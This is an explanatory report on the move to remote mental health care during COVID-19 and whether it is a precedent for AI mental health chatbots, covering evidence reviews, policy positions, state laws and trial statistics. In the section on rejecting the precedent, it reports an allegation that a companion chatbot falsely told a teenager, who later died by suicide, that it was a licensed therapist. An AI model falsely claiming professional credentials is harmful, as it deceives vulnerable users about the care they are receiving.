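# Emergency remote mental health care during COVID-19 as a precedent for AI mental health tools

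## How mental health care moved online in 2020 and what reviewers concluded

Remote mental health care, also called telemental health or telepsychiatry, is assessment or treatment that a human clinician gives over video, phone or text. It had existed for decades, but few services used it much until March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic made it, within weeks, the usual way to see a therapist or psychiatrist in many high-income countries. Reviewers mostly judged the change acceptable for the time being and left its long-term effects open. The episode is now relevant to software that itself talks with people in distress, which is also spreading ahead of long-term evidence.

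### The shift and the partial return

Research on remote care before 2020 was favourable but limited in scope. *Implementation, Adoption, and Perceptions of Telemental Health During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Appleton, Williams and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier studies that found video sessions comparable with in-person ones in quality of care and treatment outcomes. Many of those studies came from programmes that researchers had set up for the purpose, with volunteers as patients. Whole health systems had rarely adopted remote care.

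The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Two days later, the Australian government added phone and video appointments to the services its public insurance covers, according to *Mental health services activity monitoring quarterly data* from the national health statistics agency, AIHW. The United Kingdom announced its first lockdown on 23 March. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, daily in-person mental health encounters fell from 57,296 on 11 March to 10,931 on 22 April, while phone encounters rose from 6,348 to 34,396 and video encounters from 1,739 to 11,406. Much of the new remote care was by phone. In one US community service that Appleton and colleagues cite, audio-only contacts outnumbered video by four to one outside crisis care.

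Not all care moved online. Italian psychotherapists reported that on average 42% of their treatments broke off during the lockdown, and Austrian therapists treated fewer patients in total than before. An Oxford-led review of 101 papers, *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Global Delivery of Mental Health* (2022), found that remote care rose rapidly in many countries. It also found that services could not treat some patients remotely, including people on clozapine (an antipsychotic that requires regular blood tests) and people who receive their medication by long-acting injection. The reviewers found no quantitative studies from low-income countries.

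Estimates of how far the use of remote care fell back depend on the data used. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending*, analysed claims to Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Lo, Rae and colleagues (2022), in *Telehealth Has Played an Outsized Role Meeting Mental Health Needs*, used electronic records from US hospitals and clinics. Hidalgo-Padilla, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the shift in psychiatric care*, counted consultations at a large public mental health provider in south London. *Assessing service usage and protective factors in a pediatric psychiatry clinic* covers a single American clinic for children.

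| What the source counts | Before | During the emergency | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues: remote share of Medicare mental health claims | 2.1% | 54.4% (March–December 2020) | 42.9% (2021–2023) |
| Lo and colleagues: remote share of mental health and substance use visits | under 1% | 40% (March–August 2020) | 36% (March–August 2021) |
| Hidalgo-Padilla and colleagues: average remote consultations per patient | 0.0 of 4.8 (2019) | 3.4 of 6.2 (2021) | 2.3 of 6.1 (2023) |
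| *Assessing service usage and protective factors in a pediatric psychiatry clinic*: remote share of visits | 7% | 100% (by 17 March 2020) | 48.2% (September 2022) |

Use of remote mental health care then fell, but it stayed far above its pre-pandemic level, while other medical care mostly returned to in-person visits. HealthDay's *Use of telehealth much greater for mental health* (2026) reports that, in US survey data for 2021 to 2023, more than 45% of mental health visits were remote, compared with 3.3% of other visits. Remote sessions also seem mostly to have replaced in-person ones, since McBain and colleagues found that monthly mental health claims rose only from about 9,000 per 100,000 beneficiaries before the pandemic to about 9,400 after it.

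### The first-wave review

Appleton and colleagues searched for research published between January and early December 2020 and included 77 papers. Of these, 57 came from five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Spain), and the rest include work from India, China and North Macedonia. The Mental Elf's *Telemental health*, a blog summary of this and two related studies, is not quite right in describing the papers as coming from five high-income countries.

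Only 45 of the 77 papers were primary research; the others were service evaluations, audits, and letters or editorials that contained data. Thirty-two of the 45 studied staff and nine studied service users, so many of the patient satisfaction figures are clinicians' guesses. In one survey, for instance, about 64% of therapists thought their patients found video therapy a positive experience. In a commentary printed with the review, Karen Machin and Raza Griffiths, who both have experience of mental health services, object that clinicians can misread patients and that patients do not speak freely to people who hold power over their care.

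There was even less evidence on whether patients got better. Nine of the 77 papers reported clinical outcomes, some for only a handful of people. One followed six patients at high risk of psychosis, five of whom showed reliable improvement. Another reported that 13 of 16 patients at an addiction service did not relapse. A third found that a group with complex psychosis stayed stable over 12 weeks. No paper assessed whether therapists still delivered treatments as designed after moving them online.

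The reviewers concluded that remote care had value in an emergency and that patients and clinicians tended to find it acceptable, "at least where the alternative to remote contacts was interrupting care". Its long-term effects on therapeutic relationships and quality of care were unknown, as were its effects on people at risk of digital exclusion, meaning those who lack a device, a connection, the necessary skills or a private place.

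Appleton and colleagues also warn against treating the success of remote care during the pandemic as proof that people want it permanently. Some of the problems may grow worse with time, and people who said they were satisfied may have been comparing remote care with the alternative, which in April 2020 was often no appointment. Satisfaction scores collected under those conditions don't show what patients would choose once clinics reopened.

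### A later and warmer review

*Changes in mental health services in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stepanova, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) is a rapid review, which gives up some thoroughness for speed. The reviewers searched the literature in August 2022 and included 33 studies, 19 of them American. They considered only English-language studies of adults in OECD countries, which are mostly rich. They did not assess risk of bias, or how far each study's design might have skewed its result.

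Their conclusion is more favourable. They judge that remote care could be "a viable alternative" to seeing patients in person, and that treatment given this way can be effective. Eight studies found no significant difference in treatment outcomes between remote and in-person care, though one found a small advantage for in-person treatment in reducing symptoms over time. Twelve of the 21 studies that measured satisfaction found it high, and none found patients or staff wholly dissatisfied. Twelve papers linked the changes to patients staying in care longer or missing fewer appointments. (A finding of no significant difference is weaker than a finding of equivalence, which requires showing that two treatments differ by less than a margin fixed in advance.)

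The same review also reported more serious problems with access. Homeless people in one British study lost evening and weekend support when a service cut its hours to nine to five, and described a "brick wall" between themselves and help. Some veterans and older patients had no equipment for remote care or could not use it. Women and Black veterans accounted for a smaller share of remote appointments than of in-person ones. Stepanova and colleagues decline to call remote care desirable in general because patients' needs for privacy, safety and access differ too much.

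Neither review explains why the two differ in tone, so the reasons have to be inferred. Timing is probably the largest. Papers from 2020 mostly describe services hurriedly switching to remote care, whereas by August 2022 researchers had been able to compare symptom scores between remote and in-person patients. The reviews also cover different people. Of the 33 later studies, 24 concerned patients, while the earlier set mainly concerned staff, who had to make diagnoses by phone. The OECD rule also excluded India, where psychiatrists in two surveys rated their satisfaction with the services they could offer at about 46 out of 100.

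The two reviews also assessed studies differently. Appleton and colleagues rated the quality of about half of the primary research as moderate to low. Stepanova and colleagues gave each study an arrow for better, worse or unchanged, without marking the size or statistical significance of the result, so a small case series could count as much as a large cohort. Their review is the better guide to what patients experienced. Its more favorable verdict on whether remote treatment works as well as in-person care rests partly on better evidence and partly on less strict assessment, so the earlier caution still applies.

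### Five doubts about the long term

The therapeutic relationship, meaning the trust and shared purpose between patient and clinician, held up reasonably well in 2020. In a survey of 190 psychoanalytic therapists, 64% reported no change in it, although only 46% felt as emotionally connected as before. But most of those patients had already met their therapist in person. Among 26 psychiatrists working by phone in Ireland, 88% found it harder to form a bond with new patients. If this is generally true, the early studies overstate how well remote care works, because the share of patients who started remotely will grow every year.

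Clinicians also worried about missing visible signs of a patient's state, such as hygiene, eye contact, restlessness and the physical signs of opioid withdrawal, none of which they could see on a phone call. Of the same Irish psychiatrists, 92% were less confident in their diagnoses. Video helps to some extent. In a survey of UK staff, 74% thought it suitable for checking the progress of a patient they knew, and about 40% thought it suitable for a first assessment. Some patients also said that clinicians were less able to help them recognise changes in their own mental health. However, video lets clinicians see the patient's home, which they cannot do in a consulting room.

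How much privacy patients had depended on their housing. Patients took sessions in closets, bathrooms and parked cars, and some censored themselves in case a relative overheard. Lockdown surely made this worse by keeping whole families at home, so of the five doubts, privacy is the most likely to have eased on its own when lockdowns ended.

Digital exclusion is harder to measure than the others because excluded people rarely appear in studies of remote care. The best early clue comes from the UK survey, in which 66% of staff agreed that remote working had made them lose contact with some service users who did not take up remote appointments. Researchers most often named people with schizophrenia, older adults and people on low incomes as lacking the technology. A later evaluation by health providers and universities in south London, *Remote consultations in mental health*, found that remote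 appointments widen access for some patients and restrict it for others, effects that an average can hide.

Early take-up is little evidence of what people prefer when they have a choice. At one US clinic, more than 95% of 244 patients accepted a video or phone appointment when the other option was to wait. In interviews with 44 British service users, which The Mental Elf summarises, most wanted a mixture of remote and in-person care. They liked remote contact for administrative or routine appointments and disliked it for therapy, where much depends on the relationship. Clinicians wanted to keep some of the flexibility but found remote sessions more tiring. The Oxford-led reviewers and Appleton and colleagues also concluded in favour of a mixture. *Trends in mental health referrals before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that in one English health trust, in-person contacts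 grew more than remote ones once lockdown ended.

### AI mental health tools

An AI mental health tool is software that itself converses with a person to support or treat their mental health, whereas remote care uses technology to relay a conversation with a clinician. Appleton and colleagues made the same distinction when choosing studies, excluding apps and websites unless their sole purpose was to let people communicate with one another.

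A rule-based tool selects its replies from a set that people wrote in advance. If a user types that they cannot sleep, the program might match the message to a category and return a prepared breathing exercise. A clinician can read every possible reply before the tool is released. A generative tool composes each reply with a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. It can respond to almost anything a user writes, so nobody can check all its replies beforehand.

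AI tools also differ in what they were built for. Purpose-built tools are designed for mental health support and may be rule-based, generative or a mixture. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are generative and designed for all kinds of tasks, but people also use them to talk about their troubles. A trial of a purpose-built tool is therefore poor evidence about a general chatbot, and results for a rule-based program do not apply to a generative one.

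Pearson (2026), in *Patients Use AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, an opinion article from the US health technology institute PHTI, writes that millions of Americans already turn to chatbots for mental health support and that most of them choose products never designed for clinical care. According to the article, more than a million people show signs of suicidal thinking in conversations with ChatGPT each week, and hundreds of thousands show signs of psychosis or mania. About 3% of conversations with Claude involve someone seeking therapy or emotional support. These figures are only a rough guide to how many people rely on chatbots for care, because the ChatGPT figures count people who show these signs whether or not they sought help, and the Claude figure counts conversations. They do show that many people use chatbots this way and that they did not wait for trials before starting.

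Pearson argues that these tools should be compared with the present system, in which many people get no care at all. Reviewers accepted remote care in 2020 under similar conditions, but does a judgement about human clinicians working by phone in an emergency apply to software that replaces the clinician's side of the conversation? Even if it does, the evidence from 2020 covered weeks or months and left doubts about the long term unresolved. Can short studies that find no difference, whether of remote care or of AI tools, justify using either for years?

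## Three views of what the pandemic shows about AI tools

People who write about or regulate AI mental health tools disagree over whether the tools should spread before anyone knows their long-term effects. Some would adopt them now and learn from their use. Others would allow them provisionally and require proof for continued use. A third group rejects remote care as a precedent because clinicians still provided it in 2020. Few of these people argue explicitly from the pandemic, so parts of each case are reconstructed from what its proponents have written about AI.

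### Adopt now and learn from use

The fullest comparison comes from Watrous (2025), the chief clinical officer of Modern Health, a company that provides mental health care to workplaces. *AI in Mental Health Care Is New* lists the growth of remote care during the pandemic among a series of breakthroughs that began with the psychiatric drugs of the 1950s and now includes AI. Each met with scepticism at first. "We've been here before," she writes. The argument below combines hers with statements from others who favour early adoption.

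1. Remote care came first and the rules afterwards. Therapy went online within months, Watrous writes, and "Licensure, privacy, and safety protocols followed."
2. It kept people in care. In her words, digital services "went from an alternative to a lifeline".
3. The fears mostly came to nothing. The pandemic helped to settle doubts about whether patients could or would use video, according to the World Economic Forum's *Can telemedicine replace in-person mental health appointments?* (2022).
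4. Waiting has victims too. Alison Darcy, who founded the therapy chatbot Woebot, argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025) that people should weigh the risk of biased AI against the "significant disparities that are baked into today's system".
5. Evidence can come from use. Under TEMPO, a pilot scheme of the US medical devices regulator, the FDA, some manufacturers may ask to offer digital treatments without prior authorisation while they report results. Michelle Tarver, who runs the regulator's devices centre, says the scheme will "responsibly encourage innovation while collecting real-world evidence".

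The conclusion is that health services should offer AI tools now and correct them, and the rules around them, as results come in.

Watrous, the clinician who draws the comparison most fully, doesn't go that far. She wants tools made for health care to meet "strict standards for safety, privacy, and clinical oversight" before anyone uses them in care, and she warns people not to mistake ChatGPT or Claude for health care. By her account, remote care did not have to meet such standards first in 2020, and its protocols came later.

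Blackham (2021), in *Transforming mental health care with AI-powered telehealth*, links pandemic telehealth to AI tools with less hesitation. Blackham wrote that the pandemic had made remote consultations "the new normal" and that combining them with AI chatbots was "set to transform" mental health care worldwide. This was a forecast by someone with a stake in it, since Blackham ran a technology company and was writing in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Darcy and the US officials do not cite the pandemic as evidence. They argue from the current shortage of care and from how quickly digital products change, and the link to 2020 is this report's reconstruction.

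The third of the five premises has the weakest support. Patients learned to use video, which shows that one fear was exaggerated but does not address clinicians' doubts about their own side of remote care. The fourth premise has stronger support. Darcy reports early data from Virtua Health, a New Jersey provider, where patients followed up with Woebot at about four times the rate at which primary care patients completed an ordinary mental health referral. More than three-quarters of the encounters took place outside clinic hours. These figures come from a founder, and opening an app takes less effort than attending an appointment, but they fit the claim that many people with a referral never reach a clinician.

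The pandemic also comes up as a cause of the rush towards chatbots. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *An AI chatbot may be your next therapist* (2023) points out that pandemic stress led millions more people to seek treatment when therapists were already scarce, and calls the result "a market bonanza" for entrepreneurs. That explains why companies built the tools but gives no reason to think they work.

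### Adopt provisionally and require proof

A more cautious reading of 2020 starts from what happened after the emergency. Its premises come mostly from academic reviewers and learned bodies.

1. Stopgaps stay. In August 2020, when most therapists had been online for about five months, Kluger (2020), in *Thanks to Coronavirus, Teletherapy May be Here to Stay*, already thought that of all the kinds of remote medicine, "this one might stick". It did, as the later Medicare claims show.
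2. The long-term question stays open in the meantime, as it did in the review by Appleton and colleagues.
3. AI tools have spread in the same order, with use first and study later. "Research on societal implications has not kept up," according to the introduction to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report.
4. Nobody has shown that the benefits last. When the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published its report in 2025, no study had examined "what happens when users stop interacting" with tools built on language models, or whether their improvement persisted.
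5. A substitute can drive out the thing it stood in for. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences report warns that AI tools "could inadvertently displace in-person services in rural or low-resource settings".

The conclusion is that health services should admit AI tools only for a limited time, and that developers should have to produce long-term evidence before it ends.

Nobody quoted here combines those points in quite this way. Balcombe's *Digital Mental Health Post COVID-19* comes closest. It treats AI chatbots as part of the digital expansion that followed the pandemic, and lists their problems as "insufficient evidence of clinical effectiveness and safety", users who soon give up, and unclear privacy rules, among others. The Academy's report mentions the pandemic only as having sped up remote care and made digital tools seem normal. Its contributors answered a shared set of questions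 separately rather than reaching a joint verdict, which is why it includes Darcy alongside people who think a chatbot should never act as a therapist. The cautious premises above come from its introduction and background sections.

Some of those contributors do want limits, but on what AI tools do rather than how long they are used. Marian Croak, a vice president at Google, thinks generative AI needs more research and regulation before it treats anyone directly. Meanwhile, she would evaluate lower-risk uses such as scheduling, note-taking and training new therapists. Daniel Barron, an assistant professor at Harvard Medical School, would let AI stand in for a professional only "in limited, validated cases" where nobody else is available for the job. Such limits are easier to enforce than a deadline, because a clinic that has come to depend on a tool will find it hard to stop using it.

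Two facts count against the argument for a time limit. First, many of the legal exceptions of 2020 have ended, but remote care has lasted as a habit even where they did. The Academy's report notes that states which had let patients see clinicians across state lines have often restored their licensing rules. Second, most people who use chatbots for support never needed permission. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 13% of under-18s and 22% of adults have sought mental health advice from one, although the tools "are not clinically validated". A deadline could bind a clinic or the maker of a purpose-built tool, but it would have little effect on a general chatbot on someone's phone.

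### Reject the precedent

For a third group, the quality of the evidence from 2020 is beside the point, because that evidence concerns something else.

1. Remote care changed how patients reached a clinician, and the clinician stayed. This premise is a reconstruction.
2. The clinician is what makes therapy work. "What cures is the relationship between the therapist and the patient," writes Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at MIT, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report.
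3. Software cannot take the clinician's place in that relationship. It has not lived a human life, Turkle argues, and "Without stakes, it has no standing to talk about fear, love, or loss."
4. Patients also need someone who answers for their care. The American Psychological Association told the US Federal Trade Commission in 2024 that "the fundamental purpose of professional licensing is consumer protection", in a letter that appears in a legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026).

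The conclusion is that success with clinicians on video is no evidence for software that works alone.

Turkle does not mention the pandemic, and the Californian analysis is based on licensing law and lawsuits. In one lawsuit, a mother alleges that a chatbot on the companion app Character.ai told her son, who later died by suicide, that it had been a licensed therapist since 1999. The contrast with remote care is therefore a reconstruction, but it requires little beyond the definitions of remote care and AI tools.

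Darcy disputes the second premise. She replies that clinical research treats the relationship as one helpful factor among several, and that a purpose-built chatbot can form a working alliance with users. Researchers measure this alliance by asking users whether they agree with the tool on goals and tasks and whether they feel it cares about them. Darcy sees the bond as a way to get people to do the demanding work of therapy. Turkle would accept that users give such answers but deny that the answers show a relationship, since people can feel understood by a program that understands nothing. More questionnaires cannot settle that dispute. Better outcome data might, at least for people who judge therapy by its effect on symptoms, but Turkle thinks therapy should build a person's capacity for relationships, which a short symptom scale won't capture.

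The fourth premise does not depend on any of this. Someone could believe that chatbots reduce depression and still want a licensed person to be responsible when one fails. Legislators have mostly focused on this part of the argument.

### State laws on AI therapy

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. The laws it calls bans are quite different from one another. A guide on an app maker's website, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), summarises the statutes of five of these states and Utah, which takes the opposite approach.

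| State | In force | What the law forbids | What it allows or requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it; letting AI make therapeutic decisions, talk therapeutically with clients or detect emotions | AI on recorded or transcribed sessions, with written notice and consent |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Presenting AI as a therapist or doctor; offering a system "specifically programmed" to give professional mental health care; using AI as a school counsellor or in a clinician's direct care | State guidance on safe use of AI and on free crisis services |
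| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it; letting AI make therapeutic decisions or set treatment plans | AI on recorded sessions, with written informed consent |
| Vermont | Passed June 2026 | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it | Therapy that a licensed professional provides |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Advertising or representing AI as a qualified mental health professional | No further conditions |
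| Utah | May 2025 | Selling or sharing what users type; using it to target advertisements | Mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI |

Tennessee's law regulates advertising, so a company there may offer a chatbot that talks people through depression if it doesn't present the chatbot as a qualified professional. Illinois, Rhode Island and Vermont come closest to putting the third view into law, since they require a licensed person to conduct the therapy, whatever the product is called. Nevada restricts both what companies claim about a product and the product itself. Colorado and Maine are harder to place because it is less certain how strict their laws are. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) also lists them among the states that acted this year, but Moen, who includes only laws that he could read on an official site, does not count either among the states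 with laws aimed at AI therapy.

The strict laws probably restrict purpose-built tools the most. Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" describes a therapy app much better than a general chatbot, and a company that never offers "therapy" can argue that the Illinois rule does not apply to it. Yet most people who use AI for support use general chatbots. Darcy warns that federal regulation could have a similar result, because the approved route is so expensive that careful developers may leave it or lose out to companion apps that avoid scrutiny. Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, cover some of what the strict laws miss. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that these laws commonly require disclosure that the user is talking to AI, a protocol for crises and protection for minors, and prohibit false claims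 about licensed services. Three of the twelve laws were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

California nearly joined the strict states. Senator Steve Padilla's bill, SB 903, would have barred companies from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots and kept AI from making therapeutic decisions or judging how urgently a patient needed care. A press release from his office, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, describes the aim as care by "trained professionals, not artificial intelligence (AI) algorithms". Associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists co-sponsored the bill, and the state's medical and hospital associations opposed it. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate.

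Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected to how broad the restrictions were, including a requirement that professionals approve routine screening results, and invited further work on protecting professional judgement. He signed a narrower bill, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed clinicians. California already prohibited AI products from implying that a licensed professional is providing the care. Its law is therefore at least as restrictive as Tennessee's, although Ruder does not list it.

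One exemption in SB 903 suggests that its supporters disagreed with Turkle's view that only a person can give therapy. As the bill stood in June, an AI tool could have conducted therapeutic conversations if the FDA had approved it for that use and it met federal privacy rules. The exemption makes sense if legislators would accept software in the clinician's role once a regulator had seen proof. On that point, they are closer to the people who would allow AI tools provisionally.

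### Five points of disagreement

The three positions part on five matters, most of which evidence can at least narrow.

1. Whether anyone showed remote care to be equal to in-person care. Early adopters need this for their claim that the fears of 2020 were mistaken.
2. Whether any equality lasted. If patients treated remotely did as well after several years, the cautious reading of the pandemic loses much of its force. If nobody measured it, the same gap could open again with AI.
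3. Whether AI tools have evidence to match. Darcy counts eighteen randomised trials from Woebot's research programme, while the Academy's background sections stress how little anyone knows about what happens after people stop using a tool.
4. Which conditions of 2020 still hold. Those who reject the precedent think that the loss of the clinician outweighs every similarity. Early adopters answer that many people have no clinician to lose, which makes it important whether a lasting shortage can count as an emergency.
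5. Whether emergency permissions end. A provisional licence for AI tools is only worth having if regulators will let it expire, and the pandemic offers a record of what they did with the exceptions they made for remote care.

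## Whether trials showed video therapy equal to in-person therapy

Many studies, including eight that Stepanova and colleagues reviewed, found no significant difference between remote and in-person treatment. Early adopters can cite them when they say that the fears of 2020 were mistaken. The best of this research comes from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. On average, those trials show little difference between video and in-person care. But most had too few patients to show that the two work equally well, and hardly any followed patients for longer than a year.

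### How to test for equality

Researchers usually measure the gap between two treatments in standard deviations, which reflect how widely patients' scores vary, so that they can compare trials that used different questionnaires. By convention, a gap of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. If in-person therapy were better by 0.2, the average in-person patient would do better than about 58% of video patients. In the figures below, a negative gap means in-person patients did better.

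Each trial gives an estimate of the difference in outcomes between video and in-person therapy, with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. In an ordinary test, researchers assume that the treatments do not differ and drop that assumption only if the interval excludes zero. Small trials have wide intervals, which usually include zero. "No significant difference" may therefore mean that the treatments are alike or that the trial was too small to detect a difference.

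Tests of noninferiority and equivalence reverse the burden of proof.

1. Before the trial, researchers fix a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept in return for what the new treatment offers, such as less travel.
2. They assume that the new treatment is worse than the old one by at least that much.
3. They run the trial and work out the gap and its confidence interval.
4. To show noninferiority, the lower end of the interval must lie above the margin. With a margin of 0.20, it must be higher than −0.20. The upper end can be anywhere.
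5. To show equivalence, the whole interval must lie between −0.20 and 0.20.

With a margin of 0.20, an interval from −0.15 to 0.45 shows noninferiority but not equivalence. An interval from −0.50 to 0.30 shows neither, although the difference would not be significant in an ordinary test. With an interval from −0.18 to −0.02, the new treatment is both significantly worse and equivalent, because the loss is real but within the limit the researchers had agreed to accept.

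The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the margin, which is a clinical judgement. With a margin of 0.5, video therapy could be moderately less effective than in-person therapy and still count as equal. Researchers also have to choose the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they could pick one that gives the conclusion they want.

### Twelve trials and a wide interval

In *Comparing Video-Based and Face-to-Face Psychotherapy*, Meyer-Keirath, Wallis and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of video. They accepted only randomised trials of individual therapy for adults, with at least 500 minutes of treatment and no more than a third of the video group's sessions in person. They excluded therapy given only by phone. From 11,386 records they kept 12 trials with 900 participants. Six of the trials treated post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and eleven used cognitive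 behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that works on habits of thought and behaviour.

At the end of treatment, the pooled gap was −0.09 (confidence interval −0.52 to 0.33), which is not a significant difference. With a margin of 0.20, however, the result fails the test of noninferiority because −0.52 is far below −0.20, and it fails the test of equivalence because the interval extends past the margin at both ends. The data are consistent with a true gap of −0.52, which would mean the average in-person patient does better than about 70% of video patients, and with a gap of 0.33, which would mean the average video patient does better than about 63% of in-person patients.

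The reviewers acknowledge most of this. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low, partly because the interval includes both important benefit and important harm, and they warn that finding no significant difference is not evidence of noninferiority. But they had also predicted no significant difference, and that prediction is easier to confirm with smaller trials.

They also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true gap would probably fall in a new setting with other patients and therapists. It runs from −1.65, a very large advantage for in-person therapy, to 1.46, a very large advantage for video. A particular clinic can therefore predict little about its own results from the average.

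Much of this spread comes from one Iranian trial of a short, intensive psychodynamic therapy for medically unexplained pain. Patients treated in person improved, and those treated by video did not. Without this trial, the average gap moves to 0.03, and the share of the variation that lies between trials falls from 66% to 11%. The trial's researchers attributed the difference to the lack of direct eye contact over video. They may be right, but their trial differed from nearly all the others in diagnosis, type of therapy and country, so nobody can tell which of these mattered.

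### How many patients a trial needs

A standard formula gives the number of people that a noninferiority trial needs in each arm, meaning each of the groups it compares:

number per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ margin²

A noninferiority trial with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations needs about 390 people per arm, calculated as 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.20². The 1.96 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring noninferiority to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of showing noninferiority if the two treatments are equal. An equivalence trial needs more people, about 525 per arm, because both ends of the confidence interval have to fall within the margin.

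The average arm in the Meyer-Keirath review had about 33 people. In a trial of that size, the confidence interval extends roughly 0.48 on either side of the estimate. Even if the two treatments were identical, the trial couldn't show equivalence within 0.20, and it would show noninferiority about one time in eight. If in-person therapy were better by 0.2, an ordinary significance test would miss the difference about seven times in eight.

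Pooling the trials helps, but only to a limited extent. If all 900 people had taken part in a single trial, the interval would extend about 0.13 on either side of the estimate. The pooled interval is more than three times as wide, mainly because the trials' results differed. More small trials will not narrow it much unless researchers also find out why.

### The case for offering video anyway

In a commentary, *Supporting Video-Based Psychotherapy While Asking Who Benefits and Who Remains in Treatment*, Souza, Jansen and da Silva (2026) apply the same 0.20 benchmark to the pooled result and also conclude that it does not establish equivalence. Their second criticism is that symptom scores at the end of treatment describe only the patients who were assessed. Others may be missing because they never started therapy, dropped out, or finished treatment but missed the final assessment. Souza and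 colleagues want trials to report each of these groups separately for each arm, because video could make therapy easier to start but harder to stay in, or the reverse.

Souza and colleagues still consider video a reasonable option. They would have clinicians offer it, decide with the patient, and track symptoms, attendance and safety. They oppose using the review to justify replacing in-person care or to assume that video saves money. This seems right. Offering video as a choice needs less proof than replacing in-person care with it, because a patient who does badly on video can go back to the clinic if it is still open.

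Video can also save patients time, a benefit that symptom scales do not measure. *Home-Based Psychiatric Outpatient Care Through Videoconferencing for Depression* (Hungerbuehler, Valiengo and colleagues, 2016) reports a Brazilian trial of follow-up care for mild depression. Participants spent on average three hours travelling to and from the hospital, while a video appointment took them about 30 minutes in all.

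Video may also improve attendance. Akalın and Şentürk Cankorur (2026), in *Symptom Trajectories and Attendance in Face-to-Face and Online Psychiatric Follow-Up*, followed 120 people with depression in Ankara for six months. Online patients attended 89% of their scheduled sessions, compared with 76% for in-person patients. But patients chose their own format, so those who picked video may have been more likely to attend anyway. They also began with milder depression, and their advantage in symptoms disappeared after the researchers adjusted for that difference.

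### Stronger evidence for video

The best-designed test of video in ordinary psychiatric care comes from Japan. In *Live two-way video versus face-to-face treatment*, Kishimoto, Kinoshita and colleagues randomised 199 patients with depression, anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder at 19 institutions. One group had at least half its appointments by video, and the other had all of them in person. After 24 weeks the researchers compared the groups on the mental component of a quality-of-life questionnaire. With an expected standard deviation of 12, their preset margin of 5 points was about 0.42 standard deviations. They calculated that they needed 92 people per arm, close to the 90 that the formula above gives.

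Video patients averaged 48.5 points and in-person patients 46.7. The difference was 1.82 points in favour of video, with an interval from −1.12 to 4.77, so the lower bound was well above the trial's margin of −5. The result would also have met a margin of 2 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations of the observed scores. Video patients also spent less time on each appointment, 43 minutes against 79, and paid less. An editorial whose title ends "let's stop waiting for the future to arrive" accompanied the trial in PCN (2024).

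The result is less decisive than it looks, partly because the main test compared scores at week 24, not change since the start, and the video group started about 2.5 points ahead. By the trial's model, video patients gained about 1.0 point over the 24 weeks and in-person patients about 2.1. If the interval around this 1.1-point shortfall were as wide as the published one, its lower end would be about −4, which is within the trial's 5-point margin but outside a 2-point one. This rough calculation suggests that the trial supports noninferiority only by its own fairly generous margin.

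The choice of patients matters more, because their doctors had judged all of them stable enough for video and the trial excluded people who seemed likely to need urgent care. On average, they had been in treatment for more than six years, including about three with their current psychiatrist, who stayed in charge of their care in either format. Depressed patients began with average scores near the line between mild depression and none. Few people in either arm had much room to improve, and showing that two treatments keep stable patients stable is easier than showing that both make ill patients well. The trial therefore doesn't resolve the concern of the Irish psychiatrists who found it hard to form a bond with new patients by phone in 2020.

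The video group also had about 23% of its later appointments in person. This was sensible care, but it made the two arms more alike, and in a noninferiority trial that makes the new treatment more likely to pass. In a later analysis, results for the 38 patients who used only video also met the noninferiority margin. But these patients were not randomised to use only video, so they may have been the ones it suited.

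*Telepsychiatry versus face-to-face treatment* (Hagi, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2023) is the largest pool of trials, combining 26 comparisons with 2,290 people. The difference between video and in-person care was 0.064, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.173 (signs reversed here so that negative numbers favour in-person care). The whole interval lies between −0.20 and 0.20, so the result would pass an equivalence test with that margin. Hagi and colleagues did not set the margin in advance, but their review is still the best evidence that video and in-person care give similar results on average.

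This interval is much narrower than that of Meyer-Keirath and colleagues because Hagi and colleagues had more than twice as many participants and apparently did not include the outlying Iranian trial. That trial studied unexplained pain, which is not among the diagnoses they list. They also included a wider range of patients and treatments, from children with tics to older people with memory problems. Because the average covers such different groups, some patients could still do worse with remote treatment, even though the interval is narrow. In the one trial of eating disorders, in-person treatment was better by 0.37. In a trial of substance misuse, far more people dropped out of remote treatment. Either finding could be due to chance, and the substance misuse trial had only 85 participants.

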